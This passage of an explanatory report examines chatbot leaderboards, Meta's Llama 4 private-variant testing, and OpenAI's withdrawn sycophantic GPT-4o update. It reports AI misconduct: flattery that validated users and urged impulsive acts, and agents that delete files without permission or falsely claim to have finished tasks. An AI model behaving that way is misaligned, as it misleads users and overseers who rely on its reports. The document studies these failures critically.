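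These effects are small for any single vote, but the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The middle of the table is crowded, with only 15 points between 15th place and 27th in Compar:IA's public ranking of June 2026. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 11% rise in the odds of winning a vote equals 18 points.

The choice of features matters most for models with unusual habits. GPT-5.3, which writes fairly concise answers, rose from 45th to 27th when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone. Adding length and language lifted it 43 places in total. Compar:IA's live ranking adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 3.1 from second to 28th. GPT-5.3's rank therefore depends largely on whether the organiser treats length as style.

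### Bias or quality?

A positive coefficient shows that voters tended to choose answers with more of a feature, but not that they were wrong to do so. Someone looking for a safe dose of a medicine may find it faster if it is in bold. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Schneider and colleagues, which combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants and found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people, on average, remember and apply material. Those participants were learning from teaching materials, not choosing between chatbots, but the result makes it plausible that formatting helps voters too. If it does, style control takes points away from models that write clearer answers.

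On Compar:IA, a model's average use of bold text, lists and headers had a correlation of 0.60 with its unadjusted score. This could be because formatting raised the scores, or because better models have learned to organise their answers well and so use more formatting.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting the ranking for formatting lowered its correlation with all seven outside measures they used. For 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.72 to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting, and to 0.64 after the full adjustment. If presentation were mostly a distraction, removing its effect should have brought the ranking closer to tests that don't depend on votes.

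All seven of those declines were small enough to be due to chance, and they aren't independent, since many of the same models appear in each comparison. The outside measures also lean towards science, maths and code, while Compar:IA's visitors also ask about many other subjects. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 3.1 was in the Epoch comparison. The test provides no evidence that the adjusted ranking is more accurate than the unadjusted one, but it is too weak to show that it is less accurate.

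Evidence from Arena more strongly supports the idea of bias. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied about 128,000 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025. They had a language model grade the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, then estimated voters' preferences using accuracy, style and the model's identity together. An answer one standard deviation longer than an equally accurate one won 60% of the time. An answer scoring 10 for accuracy beat an otherwise similar one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. Voters penalized larger errors more, preferring an answer scoring 7 to one scoring 3 in 73% of cases.

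Voters therefore seem to reward length beyond any gain in accuracy. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because an accurate answer can be incomplete. The grader may also have missed errors that voters noticed. A second model regraded a sample and agreed with the first on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for about 81% of answers.

The same estimates suggest that voters disagree about style. The average voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% prefer one without. About 46% dislike emoji, and 9% prefer shorter answers. Style control as LMSYS designed it gives each feature the same value for all voters, so it adjusts for the average preference but not for individual differences.

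It is hard to tell from a coefficient why people voted as they did. For example, Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and training data, found that users of its Showdown leaderboard tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people took the delay as a sign of careful thought, but slower models may also have given better answers in ways that its other measurements missed. The same problem applies to bold text, which, unlike a longer wait, may also be useful in itself.

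### What an experiment could settle

To find out whether formatting itself changes votes, researchers need to vary it at random while keeping the words the same. LMSYS wrote in August 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a very small human test of preference for Markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, bullets and bold text. Two people each compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the formatted one in 57% of their 60 verdicts. With so few verdicts, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so people might have no preference or a strong one. Four of the five AI judges chose the formatted answer 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Researchers who want to know how formatting affects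 voters therefore can't safely substitute AI judges for them.

A busy leaderboard could run a much larger test. It would need roughly 1,200 votes for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 54%, and Arena was collecting that many in a few hours in August 2024. A clear result would show that formatting wins votes, but it wouldn't show whether formatting misleads voters.

To test whether formatting misleads voters, researchers would need answers whose quality they already knew. They could pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and randomly format both, neither or only one. If formatting helps people read, they should choose the correct answer more often when both answers are formatted than when neither is. If formatting misleads them, the incorrect answer should gain votes when only that answer is formatted. Both effects could occur at once, and the experiment would measure the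 size of each.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji varied the flaws in machine-written answers and asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. These judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is more direct evidence that presentation can outweigh accuracy, though a very short answer can also be less useful because it leaves things out.

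### What the adjustment leaves in place

Style control can adjust only for traits that someone has measured, and the 2024 version ignored tone. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emoji to the calculation, using a language model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so the very positive answers may have had other advantages. After the adjustment for tone and emoji, xAI's Grok 3 fell and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Emoji had almost no effect once the calculation included the other features.

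False confidence is harder to adjust for. Suppose two answers about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril have the same length, layout and friendly tone, but one wrongly says that the combination needs no special care. S is zero, so the adjustment doesn't remove any votes that the false reassurance wins, and they still raise the model's score. Some of the errors in Surge AI's vote audit could also survive the adjustment, since a wrong cake-pan size can sound convincing without headings.

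An organiser could measure how cautiously each answer is worded. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a tentatively worded answer would win about 47.5% of the time against an equally accurate and otherwise similar answer without such wording, so voters seem to penalise doubt slightly. But adjusting for confidence would also take points from a model that was confident because it was right. To remove only the false confidence, someone has to check which claims are false. Flattery poses a similar problem, because counting compliments does not reveal which ones the user deserved.

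## Llama 4: private testing and choosing the best score

Style control adjusts for how answers look, but it can't help when a company enters a different model from the one it releases to the public. Meta did this in April 2025, when it entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on Arena.

### The model nobody could download

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. The announcement advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That score came from a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The announcement did say the score came from an experimental chat version, but many readers missed this.

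The experimental version wrote long, cheerful answers with many emoji, while the released version's answers were shorter and plainer. LMArena added the released model about a week later, and it ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Style control had moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, which gave little indication that the released model would rank so low.

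LMArena said that it had expected developers to interpret its policy differently from the way Meta did, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and promised to update its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, also denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets.

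Some voters may have had good reason to prefer the experimental version, so the 30-place gap doesn't measure how badly they were misled. But anyone who picked Maverick for its rank got a different model from the one that had earned it.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than rival closed models, which the public can use but not download.

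The study combined records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, the team collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. Models can be wrong about who made them, but in its published reply, LMArena did not dispute the count of 27.

Google had ten private variants in the same period, and Reka, a small startup, had one. The team found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Cohere had four, which it entered as experiments for the study.

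Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the platform had room for. It adds that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, including image models, which was two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

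Both accounts could be largely true if every developer was allowed to test many variants but only some knew it. LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that its earlier policy had not made this clear. There is strong evidence of extensive private testing, but much weaker evidence that LMArena deliberately favoured certain companies.

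Private testing has legitimate uses. Developers often finish with several candidate models that do well on different tasks, and public votes can help them choose. Private testing becomes a problem when the public sees only the best candidate's score.

### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and each has a true score of 1400. Their measured scores will still differ, because each variant meets different voters and questions. If the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is 10 points, then:

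measured score = 1400 + 10 × z

Here z is a random draw from the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each variant gets its own draw, and the developer publishes the score of the variant with the highest draw.

One draw falls below 1.95 about 97.4% of the time. All 27 do so with probability 0.974²⁷, or about one half. So in about half of all cases, the best score is at least 19.5 points too high. The average error is slightly larger, because the highest draw is occasionally much higher:

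expected highest draw = ∫ x × 27 × φ(x) × Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0

In this formula, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The formula weights each value by the chance that one of the 27 draws lands there and the other 26 fall below it. Multiplying 2.0 by the standard error gives 20 points, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1420 for a model whose true score is 1400.

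The overestimate grows slowly as more variants are tested. With the same standard error, the best score from two variants is about 6 points too high on average, from ten about 15 and from fifty about 22. Halving the error takes four times as many votes.

In practice, variants usually differ in quality, so choosing the best one brings a real gain as well as luck. Suppose the variants' true scores also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the best of 27 should measure about 28 points above the average variant. On average, half of that lead is real, because the variance in true scores is half the variance in measured scores (100/200).

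| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Best measured score, compared with the average variant | Real advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | +28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | +45 | 36 | 9 |

Any real advantage the chosen variant has is in winning votes on Arena. If the variants differ mainly in how long and cheerful their answers are, the developer will select for those traits, and more votes will not correct that. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence is fair only to the extent that votes reflect what users need.

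### Eleven points or a hundred?

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of private testing, but their figures conflict. In a summary of their findings, testing ten variants adds about 100 points to the best score, while in the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. Under the same assumptions, testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain. By the arithmetic above, measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second.

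LMArena objected that the original plot used random numbers with an arbitrary spread, so its values were not evidence about Arena itself. That is a good reason to reject the 100-point figure, but choosing the best score still pushes results upwards.

LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives the same answer if each variant received 3,000 votes, the opponents were evenly matched, and 36% of votes were ties or "both are bad", as in the log that Chen and colleagues studied. Each score would then have a standard error of about 5 points. The highest of 50 normally distributed scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 11 points. With the other assumptions unchanged, a standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 800 votes per variant.

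At the time, LMArena announced a tested model's score once the model had collected 2,000 votes, including those cast before its release. If 27 equally good variants each had 2,000 votes, the highest-scoring one would score about 12 points too high, enough to move a model several places near the top of LMArena's table.

Cohere also tested the effect on the live site. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of its image models, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, and two identical models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. The experiment therefore reveals no fault in Arena's scoring, but it shows that a developer who may discard the lower score can gain several places from ordinary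 noise.

A second test compared two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If they were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. However, Singh and colleagues describe these as the highest and lowest scores they obtained, which makes a large gap less surprising.

LMArena's main defence was that votes cast after release remove the selection bias. The developer chose the variant before those votes existed, so they contain no luck from the selection. If a score combines old and new votes, then approximately:

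remaining luck = initial luck × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

Suppose a model starts with 2,000 votes and a score that is 12 points too high by luck. After 2,000 new votes the score is still 6 points too high, and after 18,000 it is about 1 point too high. LMArena is right that the bias fades, but it fades slowly unless the model is popular. Ignoring the votes from before release would remove the bias immediately.

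Developers also tend to advertise their scores at launch, when fresh votes are scarcest. LMArena said it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In the example above, half of the initial boost from luck would remain when LMArena removed the label.

### Training on what voters ask

Private testing gives a developer prompts as well as scores. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

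Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. On the busiest days, one model from each company appeared in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs tend to have several of them. That may explain the imbalance, but the top companies still get more data, which they can use to keep their lead.

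The two sides also disagreed about how much data went to models that anyone can download. LMArena said that the paper put open models at 8.8% and that the true figure was 40.9%. The paper sorts models by licence and gives 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama. Together they make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so most of this dispute is about what counts as open.

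Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model to see whether Arena data helps a model win. Each copy got the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of its examples came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge |
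|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted gain of up to 112% comes from this result, since 49.9 is 112% more than 23.5. The model went from losing about three in four comparisons with Llama to being roughly even with it. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is graded by a model, not by human voters, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models much as voters do and still overstate the gain from training on similar material.

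The experiment also does not rule out a real improvement. Real conversations may be good training for a chatbot, especially compared with a mix that includes maths, code and other exercises, and a multiple-choice test would not detect better conversation.

More recent evidence from Arena suggests that training on its votes can raise a model's place on its live leaderboard. In October 2026, the company described training image generators on 5 million Arena votes, combined with rewards based on written rubrics. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's live image ranking. The result may not apply to text models, and the pictures may really have improved.

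Repeated questions could add to the advantage. In single-message conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average. About 7% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. Arena's new questions therefore protect less against contamination than they seem to, although most questions still change from month to month.

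### Models that stop appearing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of closed models and 88 to 89% of open ones. The larger problem may be that so few old models remained, because the scores of those that dropped out depend on battles from a time when people asked different questions. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

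A simulation in the paper shows how retiring a model can distort a ranking. Four models compete on two kinds of task, and the second kind gradually becomes more common. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. If D is retired halfway through, B keeps its early wins and avoids many later defeats. This and similar changes in other pairings produce a different final ranking, even though every vote is honest. The researchers chose an extreme case, so the simulation shows how the distortion can happen but doesn't measure its effect on Arena's real rankings.

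### What LMArena agreed to change

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. LMArena announced changes in response to some of them but kept the main features of private testing.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's position in its reply |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant permanently | Publishes results only for publicly available models, and will label some scores as provisional |
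| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Any developer may test as many as capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | Will explain retirement more clearly, with no promise of equal shares |
| Choose pairings to reduce uncertainty, without favouring large companies | Will keep showing the best models more often |
| List all retired models | Will mark them as retired |

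Arena's rules of April 2026 still allow private testing. Readers would learn from the provisional label that luck may have affected a score, but not how many variants the developer tried or how the others scored. With that information, they could do the calculation above.

### When the ranked companies are customers

Private testing has since become part of Arena's business. The company launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue, the yearly total implied by recent sales, had reached $100 million by June 2026. LMArena (2026) announced a valuation of $1.7 billion in January, and in October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

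The research firm Sacra says developers pay to test models before release, and pay more as they use more battles, votes and prompts. Sacra infers from the rapid growth that most of the early revenue came from a few leading AI labs and large companies.

This pricing gives Arena a conflict of interest. A developer that tests 27 variants will probably need more votes, and so pay more, than one that tests three. The limit on variants that Singh and colleagues proposed would now reduce Arena's revenue.

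None of this is evidence that customers can buy a higher score. Voting is still blind, and outsiders can check the published ranking code. Arena has a strong reason to protect its reputation, because customers would get little value from a ranking that people believed was for sale. The conflict of interest matters more for decisions that voters don't make, such as how many variants a company may test, how often each model appears and when a model retires. Arena could ease the concern by stating next to each score whether the developer is a customer and how many variants it tested.

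Customers also have good reason to use what they buy. In a post by LMArena, Bucky Moore of the investment firm Lightspeed called the company's data "an indispensable ingredient to how frontier labs improve their products". If votes are a poor measure of usefulness, those products may become more popular with voters without becoming more useful.

### Scoring agents for honesty

Arena has also begun to measure things that voters can easily miss. The Arena Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which they worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists three behaviours that the index tracks: taking actions the user did not ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

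Ordinary voting is a poor way to catch agents that falsely claim to have checked their work, because a voter who reads the claim will probably be pleased whether or not it is true. Arena reports that leading models still make such false claims and sometimes delete files without permission, though newer generations do better.

IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the preliminary index and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Arena announced the index together with its new funding and said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI. Neutrality matters more here than in a simple vote count, because someone has to define an unauthorised action and decide how serious it was. Arena updated the definitions behind its main agent ranking on 18 November.

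A safety ranking followed on 3 December. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to 15 open-weight models five times, in an environment cut off from the internet. Model graders classed the agents as having helped in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for the safest model to 44.2% for the least safe.

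This first edition left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Arena called the edition a preview and said it would test closed models the same way. Publishing poor results for a major customer would be better evidence of Arena's independence.

### Scale's 60-day delay

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, which opened in September 2025, tries to keep recent voting data away from developers. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) promises that Scale will never sell, license or share data from the past 60 days that resembles the data behind the live ranking. The voters work for Scale's Outlier platform and get free access to leading models. The site sometimes prompts them to compare two answers, and they can decline. Unlike Arena, Scale can verify their country, age, education and profession, so it can publish separate rankings for different groups.

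Scale has conflicts of interest too. It sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in June 2025, three months before Showdown opened.

The delay should make it harder to train a model on the latest questions and preferences. It works best if people's questions change quickly, but people repeated some questions on Arena month after month. A developer that serves its own model to Showdown's users might also see their prompts directly, unless its agreement with Scale prevents it from keeping them.

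The delay does not prevent selection either. A developer that can enter ten variants and see their scores can release the highest-scoring one without reading a single prompt or vote. Preventing this would require limiting the number of entries, publishing every score, or collecting new votes after the developer has chosen.

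## GPT-4o in April 2025: training on user approval

Meta never released the version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to please Arena's voters. Later in April 2025, OpenAI released a model that it had trained partly on its own users' approval. The model was an update to GPT-4o, the default in ChatGPT since May 2024, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

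### How clicks changed the training

OpenAI described the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts of the episode. After a model has learned from example answers, OpenAI gives it a prompt, has it write responses and scores them with a set of reward signals. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight in the score.

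The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI combined the signal with other changes, including to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

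An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, then:

honest answer = 8(1 − w) + 4w = 8 − 4w

flattering answer = 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If two changes to the training each raise w by 20 percentage points, starting from zero, the honest answer still leads by 7.2 to 6.6 after either change alone. After both, the flattering answer leads by 7.2 to 6.4, a problem that a team testing each change separately would not have seen.

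OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its accounts compares versions trained with and without the user feedback. But its staff seem to have reached the same conclusion internally. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that teams blamed the heavy weight training gave to exchanges that users had liked.

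### Good test results and a bad feeling

Engineers had made many versions of the update and chose the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets a new version and the company compares the reactions. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

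OpenAI's A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. They look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use, so a model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks should do well on them.

Experienced staff also chat with each new model before release, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some felt that HH was slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team's worry never became a formal finding, but the employees' account makes it harder to call the problem a surprise.

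OpenAI already had a rule against flattery in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to Fortune, the Model Spec says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". But none of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI therefore chose to trust the good numbers over a few people's impressions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

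The complaints about HH came from the most vocal users, and many others may have liked it. The backlash therefore doesn't prove that the A/B tests were wrong about the average user.

The rollback restored a March update known as GG, which was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account, described the restored version as more balanced, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

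OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as sycophancy and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. These changes address the failure because testers' doubts can now outweigh good A/B results, but they still depend on managers being willing to delay a model that users like.

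### Approval, engagement and benefit

Approval is a person's immediate verdict on an answer, such as a thumbs-up or a vote on Arena. Engagement is how much people use a product, including how long they stay and how often they return. Benefit is whether they end up better off.

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his brother's wedding over an old quarrel and asks whether he should apologise. A flattering answer would be that he was right to protect himself and that his brother owes him an apology. A candid answer would be that his absence probably hurt, followed by a two-line message he could send.

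| | When the company could measure it | After the flattering answer | After the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Within seconds | Thumbs-up | No click |
| Engagement | Within days | He returns every evening for a week to discuss his brother's texts | He sends the message and doesn't come back |
| Benefit | Months later, if at all | The brothers are not speaking | They have made up |

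Approval, return visits and real benefit often go together. A programmer whose bug is gone will click thumbs-up and return with the next one, and OpenAI told the Times that it watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. But a user can also return because the problem is still there. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and on average the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. High engagement is therefore poor evidence of benefit, although the correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more.

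In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later discover the advice was bad. It may not help the man in the example, who could still be satisfied six months later because he still believes his brother was to blame. Surge AI's Antidote aims to reward answers people would still be glad they got a month later, and it relies on specialists to judge this in advance.

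### What OpenAI wanted from LMArena

Surge AI says the pursuit of a high LMArena rank was a major driver of the sycophancy crisis, and quotes a memo in which Altman wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Altman wrote the memo in December 2025, more than seven months after the update, but Surge places it before the harm users suffered that spring.

The Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) made the memo public. The memo is strong evidence that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a high rank at the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI's models on the leaderboard, and Altman told staff to respond by making "better use of user signals".

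The evidence for the earlier period comes from unnamed people familiar with OpenAI, who told Schechner and colleagues that the company paid close attention to LMArena. They also said that, in developing GPT-4o, OpenAI trained it on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Staff called this method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LMArena, it did far better than expected, and GPT-4o reached first place in May 2024.

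People who worked on the model say its success with users led engineers to keep relying on signals of user approval in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. LMArena probably contributed by providing early evidence that the method worked.

There is much less evidence that the leaderboard shaped the April update. The added training signal came from clicks in ChatGPT, and both OpenAI and the Times attribute the choice of HH to tests on ChatGPT users, without mentioning LMArena. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to please those users regardless of the leaderboard, and it was already tracking how much GPT-4o added to ChatGPT's daily user count.

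### Whether the update did harm

OpenAI accepts that HH flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which the company said could raise concerns about mental health. It is harder to establish whether the model harmed particular people.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. They describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, but HH was available for only about five days. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also been receiving puzzling emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The cases are therefore better evidence about a series of sycophantic versions, including GG, than about HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew.

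Case reports also can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. With so many users, some would have a crisis whichever chatbot they used. OpenAI says it remains unclear how much of the harm AI causes. Some doctors think a chatbot's constant agreement can trigger or worsen delusions in vulnerable people. The transcripts make this plausible, but testing it properly would require a comparison group.

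### Experiments with flattering models

Researchers have made such comparisons for milder effects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove of the person's actions.

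The table shows the estimated effect of the approving replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
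| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People preferred the approving replies and said they would return, but became less willing to apologise or make amends, as in the example of the two brothers. These were only intentions stated after a single session. The effects on judgment were about the same whether the reply was warm or neutral, so they seem to come from the reply's verdict, which style control cannot adjust for.

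In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving model to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Its lower ratings may partly reflect a dislike of condemnation. The experiments show that approval and disapproval push people in different directions, but because no group went without advice, they can't show that an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

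*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included that missing group. Its 1,500 participants each made ten of 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they leaned, then either chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with an especially sycophantic one, or decided without chatting. The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. If people had simply taken this advice, those with opposite leanings should have moved further apart.

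Instead, the chats brought their choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the information in the advice. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would drive choices apart.

Extra sycophancy reduced this benefit, though it didn't leave people further apart than having no chat. It also made the model seem less useful and enjoyable, and may have slightly reduced people's wish to use it again, so users apparently don't want unlimited flattery. But decisions about investments and small gifts may not show how people use advice about a quarrel, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story and the person's self-respect is involved.

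*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar limit. In the study, 200 people each discussed public policy with one of four versions of the same model. On a five-point scale, a version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and an extremely sycophantic version 9%. People in the policy discussions still rated the sycophantic version about as highly as the ordinary one.

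The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences. The accurate version may also have scored lower because it sounded cold, since the instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on their own emails, and the version they used had no detectable effect on the quality of the final drafts.

Longer exposure may matter more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people who used a sycophantic model were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. When participants could choose a response style, most preferred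 the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

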